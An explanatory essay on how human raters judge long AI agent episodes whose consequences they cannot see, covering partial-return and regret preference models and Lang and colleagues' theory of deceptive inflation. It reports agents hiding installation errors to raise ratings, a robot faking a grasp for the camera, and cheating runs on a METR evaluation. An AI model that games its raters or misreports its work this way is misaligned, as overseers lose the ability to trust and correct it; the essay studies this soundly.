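# How people judge long AI agent trajectories whose consequences they cannot see

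## What does a human rater see of an agent's episode?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling outside services, clicking through a desktop, and sending messages to other agents. Developers train and test agents partly on human judgement. A human rater looks at what an agent did and scores it or picks the better of two attempts, and thousands of these judgements shape the next version. This method is easiest to trust when everything the agent did fits on one screen. Many agents now work through hundreds of steps, the rater can't see much of that work, and some of its effects appear weeks after the rating is done.

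Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up the page where customers view their invoices. The agent adds a cache, which saves results so that the system doesn't have to compute each invoice again. It runs the tests, and they pass. Then, while tidying up, it switches off an old nightly job that cleared saved results. A reviewer approves the work that afternoon. On the first of the next month, the billing department corrects several thousand invoices, but the page keeps showing the old amounts from the cache, and customers pay the wrong sums. The reviewer approved the episode, but it is not obvious which part of it they were judging.

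### Trajectories, returns and the choice formula

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. For the coding agent, it includes every command, the contents of every file at each moment, and the nightly job no longer producing output. Raters see only a *trace*, which is a record of the agent's steps in text, actions and screenshots, or a *segment*, which is a part of the trajectory that stops before the episode ends.

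Researchers put a number, the reward, on how good each state or step is by the standard the rater cares about. The *return* of a trajectory is its total reward. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write it as

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γᵀR(s_T),

where R(s) is the reward of a state s, T is the last step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards the later they come. At γ = 1 every step counts the same. The *partial return* of a segment is the reward inside the segment alone, with nothing for what follows.

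Nobody can write down R for good software engineering, so developers try to infer it from choices. In a *pairwise comparison* the rater sees two trajectories or segments, A and B, and says which is better. The standard model makes the probability of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference in their returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B)))).

The constant β sets how closely choices follow returns. With β = 1, a rater picks A half the time when the two returns are equal, 73% of the time when A's is one unit higher, and 95% of the time when it is three units higher. Researchers call such a rater, who errs less often as the gap widens, Boltzmann-rational. Lang and colleagues grant that real people do not choose this way. They consider the assumption optimistic and expect results in practice to be at least as bad as in their model.

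*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns these choices into a training signal. The agent acts, and people compare samples of what it did. A second system, the *reward model*, learns to assign rewards that make the formula match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The agent then trains to maximize the predicted reward, while new comparisons keep the reward model up to date. Lang and colleagues restate a theorem from Skalse and colleagues that supports this procedure, assuming that raters see whole trajectories and choose by the formula. Under those assumptions, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every trajectory up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best way to act.

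### Clips of a second or two

Raters saw only part of an agent's episode even in the experiments that made learning from human preferences well known. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without access to the game score or any other built-in reward. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They could also call two clips equal or say that they could not compare them. An average answer took three to five seconds. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, which had no ready-made reward, from about 900 comparisons given in under an hour.

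The reward model in these experiments explained each choice between clips by their partial returns, meaning the predicted reward added up over each clip only. Short clips saved human time. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories, which Christiano and colleagues estimated would have taken about ten times as much of it per data point. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. In the game Qbert, however, agents trained on real human feedback never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of that game were confusing to judge.

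OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes a better-known failure from the same project that the paper leaves out. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its hand in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it looked like a successful grasp. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. The fix was simple because depth was the only information missing, and someone had noticed that it was missing.

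### Four ways for information to go missing

The nightly job in the invoice example is a single step, and the reviewer could fail to consider it for four different reasons.

Some of an agent's actions may never appear in the trace. For example, the agent may have switched off a job through a background command whose output the interface does not display. This condition, in which the rater sees only some of what happened, is called *partial observability*. Lang and colleagues describe an agent that can discard the error messages from installing graphics software. A rater who sees no error cannot tell whether the agent left the system untouched or hid a failed installation. The rating therefore depends on the *rater's belief*, which is what the rater thinks happened given what they saw. If the rater takes the absence of errors as success, training rewards the agent for hiding them. Hiding errors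 in this way is an example of *deceptive inflation*, behaviour that earns reward by raising the rater's estimate of the work above its true value.

Even when the trace contains the relevant step, a reviewer with twenty minutes to read 400 steps may miss it. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had annotators go through the records of agents operating ordinary desktop software. They labelled every step by which part of the task it aimed at, whether that part was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it finished the job. This took between 5 and 20 hours per task, though forming an overall opinion is surely quicker than labelling each step. Two people working independently at that pace agreed very well, with Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.85 and 0.99 on the four questions. The information was in the record, and people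 could find it when they had enough time.

Agreement was weaker on feasibility and progress than on the other two questions. Wang and colleagues give an example much like the invoice page. If a step adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug, two judges can reasonably disagree about whether it is progress, and more reading time would not settle the disagreement.

Raters also miss things when they see only part of the record. Suppose the developer shows them a segment that ends when the tests pass, and the agent switches off the nightly job a few steps later. Raters cannot see that step, however carefully they read. The segment has a high partial return even though the full trajectory has a low return, and raters can only guess at the difference.

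Finally, the reviewer may see the step, have time to think about it, and understand exactly what it does, and still approve it because the harm depends on a billing correction that nobody has made yet. This approval is an *on-the-spot rating*, given when the interaction ends and before its consequences are known. A *hindsight rating* is given after the rater has seen the consequences, real or simulated. In the notation of Lang and colleagues, this case can also be treated as partial observability, since reward attaches to states and a system with a dormant fault is already in a worse state at the time of the review. In practice, though, it differs greatly from the other cases. Fuller logs would reveal a hidden step, more time would uncover a buried one, and a longer segment would include one that came after the cut, but none of these would show the reviewer the effects of a correction made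 next month.

Raters also can't rely on passing tests to make up for what they don't see. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, scores agents mostly on tasks that a program can check. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR notes that agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of by automatic criteria.

### How long agents now work

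The length of an agent's task can mean how long a skilled person would need to do it or how long the agent itself runs, and the two are easy to confuse. The first roughly indicates how much there is for a rater to understand, and the second how much there is to watch.

METR's *time horizon* belongs to the first kind. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a rise from about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so these estimates are better evidence that the time horizon rose than of how much it rose. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its task suite cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant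 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

One of METR's results depends on what the scorer looks at. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours if METR scored the attempts it classed as cheating as failures. If METR scored them as successes, the time horizon was more than 270 hours, well outside the range in which the test is meaningful. A rater who saw only the finished output of those runs, and had no reason to suspect cheating, would presumably have scored them as successes.

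Ordinary users are also giving agents longer tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that by May 2026, 80.6% of individual users of Codex, its coding agent, had made at least one request worth more than half an hour of a person's work, and 70.2% had made one worth more than an hour. Requests worth over eight hours were growing fastest, from a low base. Inside the company, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents in September as able to carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. They do not do so reliably. A November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), broke down success rates by task length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents finished 46% of tasks worth two to four hours of human effort without human help, up from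 23% in March, and 35% of tasks worth four to eight hours, up from 13%. Raters will therefore often see both good and bad work, and they can't judge it well by trusting or distrusting all of it.

Agents also run for more hours than anyone could watch. OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 hours of agent activity per eight-hour day. This total adds together the time of parallel agents and the helpers they launch. A researcher who spent the whole workday watching agents in real time would see less than a third of it.

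However, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on real work at OpenAI and Google, and finds that at an 80% success rate the extrapolations are 33 and 41 times the companies' internal figures. Most interactions are also still brief. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The growth was in the very longest turns, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then falling slightly. So the rater's difficulty is concentrated in a small share of sessions, likely the ambitious ones.

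People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In the same data, new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to stepping in when something looks wrong. That is sensible enough, but it doesn't catch mistakes that look fine at the time, such as switching off an old nightly job.

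### Not caring and not seeing

*Rater myopia* is the tendency of ratings to reflect what is visible now more than what follows later. The word "myopia" suggests a defect in the rater, which is sometimes fair. A contractor who will never use the invoice page may approve the change without caring what the page does next month. The reviewer in the example cares a great deal, but approves it too because they have no way of knowing what will happen later.

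An impatient rater and a patient rater who underestimates the risk of failure can prefer the same change equally often, as an invented example shows. Suppose the agent's change gains 3 units today but loses 10 when it fails in thirty days. A slower, duller fix gains 2 units today and causes no later loss. The impatient rater knows about the failure but discounts the future by about 9.5% a day, which shrinks the loss to a twentieth of its size, or half a unit. The patient rater does not discount the future but, from the trace, puts the chance of failure at one in twenty, so the expected loss is also half a unit. Both value the agent's change at 2.5 units and the dull fix at 2, so by the choice formula (with β = 1) each prefers the agent's change 62% of the time.

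A reward model trained on raters' choices cannot distinguish a patient rater who doesn't see later consequences from an impatient one who doesn't care about them. Christiano and colleagues' formula does not discount rewards within a clip. They say this could be interpreted as modelling a person who is indifferent to when things happen, and that inferring the rater's own discount rate would also be reasonable. But a discount rate inferred from these comparisons would make the patient rater look impatient, because it would reflect what the rater couldn't see.

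The two raters respond differently when they learn that the failure has happened or certainly will. The impatient rater still chooses the agent's change 62% of the time, because their judgment had already taken the loss into account. The patient rater now compares a return of −7 for the change with 2 for the alternative, and would choose the change about once in 8,000 comparisons. Training an agent on the impatient rater's verdicts gives that rater what they want, whether or not they should want it. But an agent trained on the patient rater's verdicts learns to produce work that the rater would almost always reject if they could see the consequences.

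## Do raters judge what a clip shows or what they expect to come next?

Christiano and colleagues explained each choice between clips by the reward inside them, but the patient reviewer in the invoice example also weighed a failure that would come long after the clip ended. If real raters also look past the end of a clip, a developer who assumes they judge only the clip will misread their choices. There is fairly good evidence that raters look ahead, although nearly all of it comes from toy problems with very short clips.

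### Two ways to score a clip

Under the *partial return* model, people add up the reward in each clip and tend to prefer the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far a clip falls short of the best the agent could have done from the same starting point. This shortfall is the clip's *regret*. When every action has a predictable result,

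regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)),

where V*(s) is the best achievable return from state s onwards. V*(start) is what was on offer when the clip began. The bracket holds what the agent collected plus the best it can still get. Regret is zero if the agent took a best action at every step, and positive otherwise. To predict choices, Knox and colleagues put regret into the same logistic formula as before, so that people tend to prefer the clip with less of it.

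Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 50. Two three-step clips start five steps from the goal, where the best achievable return, V*, is 50 − 5 = 45. In clip A the agent walks towards the goal and ends two steps from it, where V* is 48. In clip B the agent walks away from the goal and ends eight steps from it, where V* is 42. Both clips have a partial return of −3, but regret is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 for A and 45 − (−3 + 42) = 6 for B. With β = 1, a rater who follows partial return picks each clip half the time, while one who follows regret picks A 99.8% of the time.

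The two rules can also rank the same pair of clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that stops just before the crash, and another in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the better partial return because nothing bad has happened in it yet. The segment of the invoice episode that stops when the tests pass is similar.

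When results depend partly on chance, the regret of a step becomes V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. This removes luck from the score. Buying a lottery ticket has positive regret even in a clip where the ticket wins, although that clip has a very high partial return.

Knox and colleagues also proved that a learner can always identify the best ways to act from unlimited regret-based choices, but not always from choices based on partial return. In one example, a gamble loses 10 half the time and wins some amount the other half, while a safe option returns 0. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who compares outcomes without error ranks the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss in both cases, so the learner cannot work out from these choices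 whether to gamble. If the rater made logistic errors, the learner could infer the size of the win from how often the rater erred. Knox and colleagues call reliance on such errors "an undesirable crutch", and the theorem that Lang and colleagues restate depends on them.

### What fifty people preferred

To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game in which a van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, a coin is worth $1, and a roadblock costs $1. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and either ends the episode. Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules by driving the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. Of the 143 people who provided data, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at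 least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

In a first round, the researchers generated all possible pairs of three-step clips, nearly 30 million. They sampled from these to cover a range of differences in partial return and in state value, and deliberately included many pairs on which the two rules disagree. A second round added pairs in which only one clip reached the end of an episode, or in which the two ended at different times. They added these only to help the partial return model, which had learned reward functions that produced worse-than-random driving without them. Because the researchers chose pairs this way, the experiment is a good test of which rule fits better, but it can't show how often the rules would disagree on ordinary clips.

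Regret fitted people's choices better than partial return did. Fit was measured by cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the choice a person actually made. Random guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62, and regret scored 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 56% for the person's actual choice, so neither model predicts a single answer well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because people could also answer that two clips were equally good.

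To test more directly whether people look ahead, the researchers took pairs with the same difference in partial return and checked whether the change in V* from start to end still predicted the choice. It did, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. They then fitted a more flexible model with separate weights for the start state, the partial return and the end state, and it fitted best of all, with a loss of 0.55. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the end state had a weight of 0.94 and the start state −0.53, where pure regret would need 1 and −1. These raters gave almost as much weight to where the van ended up as to what it earned along the way, but only about half the weight that regret requires to where it began. As a result, a van that started in a bad position and made the best of it got less credit than regret would give it.

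The filtering removed almost two-thirds of the participants, so the result describes people who understood the game well. Every move also had a predictable result, with no luck involved, so the experiment could not distinguish people who judge decisions from people who judge expected outcomes.

### When a developer mistakes regret for reward

Most developers have trained reward models as though raters followed partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) works out what these models learn if raters actually follow regret. Training fits a score to each step so that the totals explain the raters' choices. In that case, each score is the step's *advantage*, which is the expected return of the chosen action minus that of the best action available. A best action scores 0 and any worse action scores less. In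 the example above, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2, because it wastes one step and needs another to undo it.

The developer mistakes these scores for rewards and trains an agent to maximize their sum. If the scores are exact, this does no harm, because the highest possible total from any state is 0 and an agent gets it only by taking a best action every time. Training also goes faster in simulation, because the score for each step already includes its long-run effects. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why the partial return model has worked so well in practice despite describing people poorly.

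Learned scores are never exact, though. The learner can add a constant to every step's score without changing how clips of equal length compare, but the constant can change what the agent does. Suppose it adds 1.5 in the example, so that a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. The scores still fit raters' choices between three-step clips as well as before, since both totals rise by 4.5. But an agent that steps forwards and then back now gains 1 on each round trip, and it can keep doing so forever if it never reaches the goal. A constant that is too low pushes the agent to end the episode as soon as possible, even when that is a bad idea. Across 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues found that the best total available from such loops strongly predicted when the mistake would help or hurt performance. Including clips that continue past the end of an episode, with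 zero reward after it, moved the scores towards the right level but didn't completely fix them.

They also reinterpret how developers fine-tuned chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. Raters compared single responses, and training then pushed the model to make each response score highly, as if nothing came after it. If raters judge by partial return, this training ignores the rest of the conversation for no good reason. If they judge by regret, they have already taken the later turns into account, and choosing the highest-scoring response is correct. The algorithm is the same under both interpretations. The second justifies the algorithm, but it assumes that raters forecast the rest of the conversation well.

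Other researchers have changed the learning method so that the reward for a step depends on what follows it. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a choice between a gamble that ends well 10% of the time and badly 90% of the time, and a safe option with no gain or loss. If the labelled comparisons happen to contain many winning gambles, an ordinary learner gives the gamble itself a high reward. The paper's method instead learns a reward for each step given the next several steps of the clip. It then averages that reward over the futures that could follow the step, weighted by their likelihood, which it estimates from a large set of unlabelled recordings. A winning gamble still gets a high reward, but the average also includes the more frequent losses. The "hindsight" comes only from recorded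 steps, so the method cannot account for a consequence that appears after the recordings stop.

### Getting raters to follow a rule

A developer can also keep the learning method and influence the raters instead. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this on the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In the first experiment, they displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it, without telling people to use it. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it, with practice and feedback. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

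The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule, applied without any allowance for error.

| Intervention | Intended rule | Control group | After intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in one game, rating in another | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
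| Training in one game, rating in another | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing raters the quantity had large effects, but this is a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate a clip's true regret would not need raters. Training had a large effect for partial return and a smaller one for regret. Rewording the question moved people about ten points towards partial return and had no detectable effect for regret. The first experiment had around 40 people in each group and the others only nine or ten, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

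In all four control groups, untrained people's choices matched regret more often than partial return, which supports the 2022 result. People seemed to find partial return an odd way to judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked trained participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. To teach partial return, the researchers had to tell people explicitly to ignore how well the van seemed likely to do later when picking a path.

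However, regret was harder to calculate. When people learned a rule in the delivery game and then rated clips from an unfamiliar space game, those who had learned regret found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to calculate it. The researchers attribute the lack of any shift in that group to fatigue, but the group also started at 73%, which left less room for a shift.

People trained on partial return followed the rule well, but the reward functions learned from their choices often failed to produce good driving. The clips came from random moves, and the comparisons included no pairs in which one clip ended early. Under partial return, such pairs are needed to determine the constant discussed above. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind.

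One more experiment tried to separate decisions from outcomes. It added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. In the control group of ten people, a rule that counts where the van actually ended up matched 67.8% of choices and regret matched 65.9%, which is too close to tell which one people were using. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it made choices significantly more likely under the regret model. Developers can influence what raters attend to by rewording a question, but not yet reliably in the direction they want.

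### Whose forecast?

The V* in the regret formula is the value of the best possible continuation, calculated with correct knowledge of how the world works. People can estimate it closely on a small grid. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that we can't assume this in general, since one reason to build AI systems is to get help with decisions that people can't make well. They propose the *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus V(end), where V is the rater's own estimate of the value of what will follow, whether or not it is correct.

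In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it taking a single step to the left, away from the treasure. Another shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. Someone who believes the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, prefers the first clip, while someone who thinks the left side is a dead end prefers the second. Suppose the rater believes the grid wraps around, but it doesn't. The regret model assumes the rater's beliefs are correct, so a learner that uses it infers that the rater values the left edge for its own sake. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return fits the reward and the forecast separately, so it can attribute the choice to a mistaken forecast.

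Marklund and Van Roy prove that under certain conditions this separation works, and that the recovered reward ranks possible futures as the rater would. One condition is that the rater expects the events in a clip to have only temporary effects. This is reasonable for a van on a grid, but less so for an agent that may have permanently deleted a company's customer records. Marklund and Van Roy also cite Christiano and colleagues' original experiments, where the learned reward functions reflected rewards that people anticipated as well as those in the clip.

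More recent learning methods model raters as looking ahead in some way, but differ on whose future the rater imagines. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses regret to simulate raters, on the grounds that labels based on partial return do not match human judgements. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the bootstrapped return. According to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), people often prefer unfinished reasoning when they expect it to turn out well, and may reverse that preference when they expect it to go wrong. *SP3O* (2026) requires raters only to understand how the agent they are judging behaves and to extrapolate from that.

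If raters judge a clip by what they expect the agent to do next, their opinion of the agent should change their ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer one well away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, so a rater who assumes perfect driving will prefer it. Training on that preference may produce a car that takes the short road and goes over the edge. The paper's model replaces the best possible continuation in the regret formula with the continuation the rater expects from this agent after training.

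In their theory, the right belief is whichever one leads raters to give labels that produce the best agent that training can achieve. They prove a bound for a simplified case with one-step clips and error-free choices. If the rater's estimate of an action's value is off by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return. At γ = 0.99, an error of 1 could reduce expected return by up to 100. The bound therefore allows small errors to cause large losses, but it doesn't show that this happens.

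Dandekar and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much raters' beliefs about an agent affect training. The agent moved through a grid with cliffs and took random actions some fraction of the time, while simulated raters held various beliefs about that fraction. When the agent made no random moves, feedback from raters who knew this produced an agent with an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.49 for raters who assumed 10% random moves. When half of the moves were random, raters with the correct belief got −7.36, and raters who assumed no random moves got −8.45. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates of random moves tested. The exception was 10%, where raters who assumed no random moves did better than raters who knew the rate.

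For the human part of the study, the researchers recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each of the 15 pairs showed a faster, riskier drive and a slower, more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. After filtering, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person were drawn at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash would be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the other would.

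This evidence is only suggestive. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. Watching a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general without changing what they expect from this car. To check people's beliefs, the researchers had GPT-4 score their written comments on the car, and the comments were more negative after the crash video. This shows people noticed the bad driving, but not that they used it to predict how each clip would continue.

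### From a small grid to a long episode

Raters of the delivery game had a full map, a price list and three moves to consider. They could count the squares to the destination, so they needed little more than care to forecast V*(end). Someone reviewing 400 steps of a coding agent's work has to estimate what the resulting system will be worth over months of use. They may also have to guess what happened, and Lang and colleagues represent that belief as a table of probabilities. The experiments support the claim that this reviewer will look ahead, but they give much less reason to expect that the reviewer will judge correctly.

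In the invoice example, if the failure is certain and the duller fix is the only alternative, the best achievable return is 2 and the agent's change returns −7, so its regret is 9. The patient reviewer thought the failure unlikely and valued the change at 2.5, which makes it the best option by their estimate, with zero regret. This reviewer is judging the quality of the decision, as the regret model describes, and still approves the change. Asking them which option reflects better decision-making would not change their answer, because they lack a fact about the nightly job.

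Raters' beliefs about the agent probably matter more in long episodes than in short clips, since more can still go wrong. A rater who sees an agent halfway through moving a database has to guess whether it will finish correctly. A rater who trusts the agent may reward a risky shortcut that only a very reliable agent could complete, as in the cliff road example, and one who distrusts it may mark down a sound plan.

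There is still little direct evidence on long episodes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most human feedback for language models concerns single responses, where the competing models of preference make the same predictions, and that, as far as they know, developers have not yet widely used multi-turn interactions in this kind of training. The grid experiments also left out a problem that is likely in long episodes, where the agent may be able to make its end state look better than it is. Raters in those experiments gave the end state almost as much weight as everything the van had earned, but the van could not make its final square look closer to the destination than it was. A coding agent often writes the closing summary that the reviewer uses to forecast what happens next.

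## What does a system learn when raters see only part of what it did?

A coding agent that influences its own trace can earn a better rating by doing better work or by making the same work look better. Lang and colleagues worked out what standard RLHF rewards when raters see only part of each episode. Their results are theorems about an idealized rater, plus a few small simulations, so they show which behavior training favors but not how often real agents learn it.

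### How good an episode looks

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. Its true value, J, is the average return G over the trajectories it might produce. The developer wants the policy with the highest J.

Lang and colleagues add an *observation function*, O, which gives the trace O(τ) that the rater sees for each trajectory τ. Several trajectories can share a trace. For example, the rater sees the same trace when an installation fails but the failure is hidden as when no installation was attempted. The rater's belief, B(τ | o), is the probability they assign to trajectory τ after seeing trace o. The rater uses this belief to calculate the expected return for each trace, then chooses between two traces by the usual logistic formula, with expected returns in place of true ones. The probabilities only have to add up to 1, so the model covers gullible and paranoid raters as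 well as sensible ones.

A standard learner fits returns to these choices as if the rater had seen the whole trajectory. With unlimited comparisons it arrives, up to a constant, at

G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) G(τ′),

where the sum runs over every trajectory τ′ that the rater considers possible. This is the return that the rater expects after seeing the trace of τ. Its average over a policy's trajectories is J_obs. Standard RLHF therefore selects the policy with the highest J_obs, which measures how good its episodes look, when the developer wanted the highest J. Two trajectories with the same trace always get the same learned return, even if the agent deleted a customer database in one of them. The same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

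This rater cares about the true return and averages over the possibilities without arithmetic mistakes, so any error in the model comes from what the rater can't see and what they assume about it.

### Why something has to give

The *overestimation error* of a trajectory is the amount by which the rater's expected return exceeds the true return, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short:

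E⁺(τ) = max(0, G_obs(τ) − G(τ))

E⁻(τ) = max(0, G(τ) − G_obs(τ)).

At most one of them is above zero for any trajectory. Averaging each one over the trajectories a policy produces gives the policy's average errors.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a truly best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than those of the best policy. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower. In the second case, the agent has given up too much J to keep the rater better informed. The paper's example is a PhD student who meets their adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest to plan. If the student spent the whole hour going through the old work in detail, the adviser would know more about it, but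 they would have no time to discuss what to do next.

The main theorem assumes that a given trajectory always produces the same trace. If training selects a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For every trajectory, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because one of the two errors is the gap and the other is zero. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

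average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J.

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. That difference equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error, so the selected policy must have a higher average overestimation error or a lower average underestimation error. Because its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, the first case is deceptive inflation and the second is overjustification.

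This result is little more than arithmetic, so it is hard to escape. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates it for any score based on a partial view of the full trajectory, without modelling what the evaluator believes. If training picks an inferior policy, the evaluation error must favour that policy over the better one by at least the difference in their true value. But a developer can't use the theorem to predict whether there will be a loss or how large it will be. Lang and colleagues also show with small examples that an overrated policy can still be the best available, and that an underrated one may not be. Deceptive inflation doesn't require any intention to deceive, only that the overestimate and the rating both grew.

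### A hidden failure

The following illustrative numbers are simplified from an example in the paper. An agent can try to install some software or skip the step. A successful installation is worth 10, a failure that appears in the log is worth −2, and skipping is worth 0. The agent can also run the installation with a setting that discards error messages. A failure hidden this way is worth −6, because nobody knows there is something to fix. Installation succeeds half the time, and a success prints the same message with or without this setting.

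The attempt is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4 with honest logging and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 with errors hidden. A rater who sees a blank log doesn't know whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure. If they assign probability p to a hidden failure, they value the blank log at −6p, and hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6p) = 5 − 3p.

| What the agent does | True value | How good it looks | With p = 0.2 | With p = 0.5 |
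|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with honest logging | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2 | 5 − 3p | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Skips the step | 0 | −6p | −1.2 | −3 |

Hiding errors looks best to the rater whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.2, the rater overestimates the value of hiding errors by 2.4 on average and judges honest logging accurately, so training produces deceptive inflation and loses 2 units of true value. At p = 0.5, training selects honest logging. If the rater is suspicious enough, training selects honest logging even when the rater can't catch the agent and is wrong about how often it hides failures.

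The threshold of 1/3 is the penalty for a visible failure divided by the penalty for a hidden one, 2/6. The chance of success and the value of success don't affect it, because they contribute equally to both kinds of attempt. In Lang and colleagues' version, the penalty is 5 for a visible failure and 5 + r for a hidden one, so the threshold is 5/(5 + r). If people mind a hidden failure only slightly more than a visible one, with r = 1, the rater has to be more than 83% sure that a blank log conceals a failure before training favours honesty. Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated ratings across a range of penalties and levels of suspicion, and the agents switched from hiding to honest logging at exactly the threshold the formula gives.

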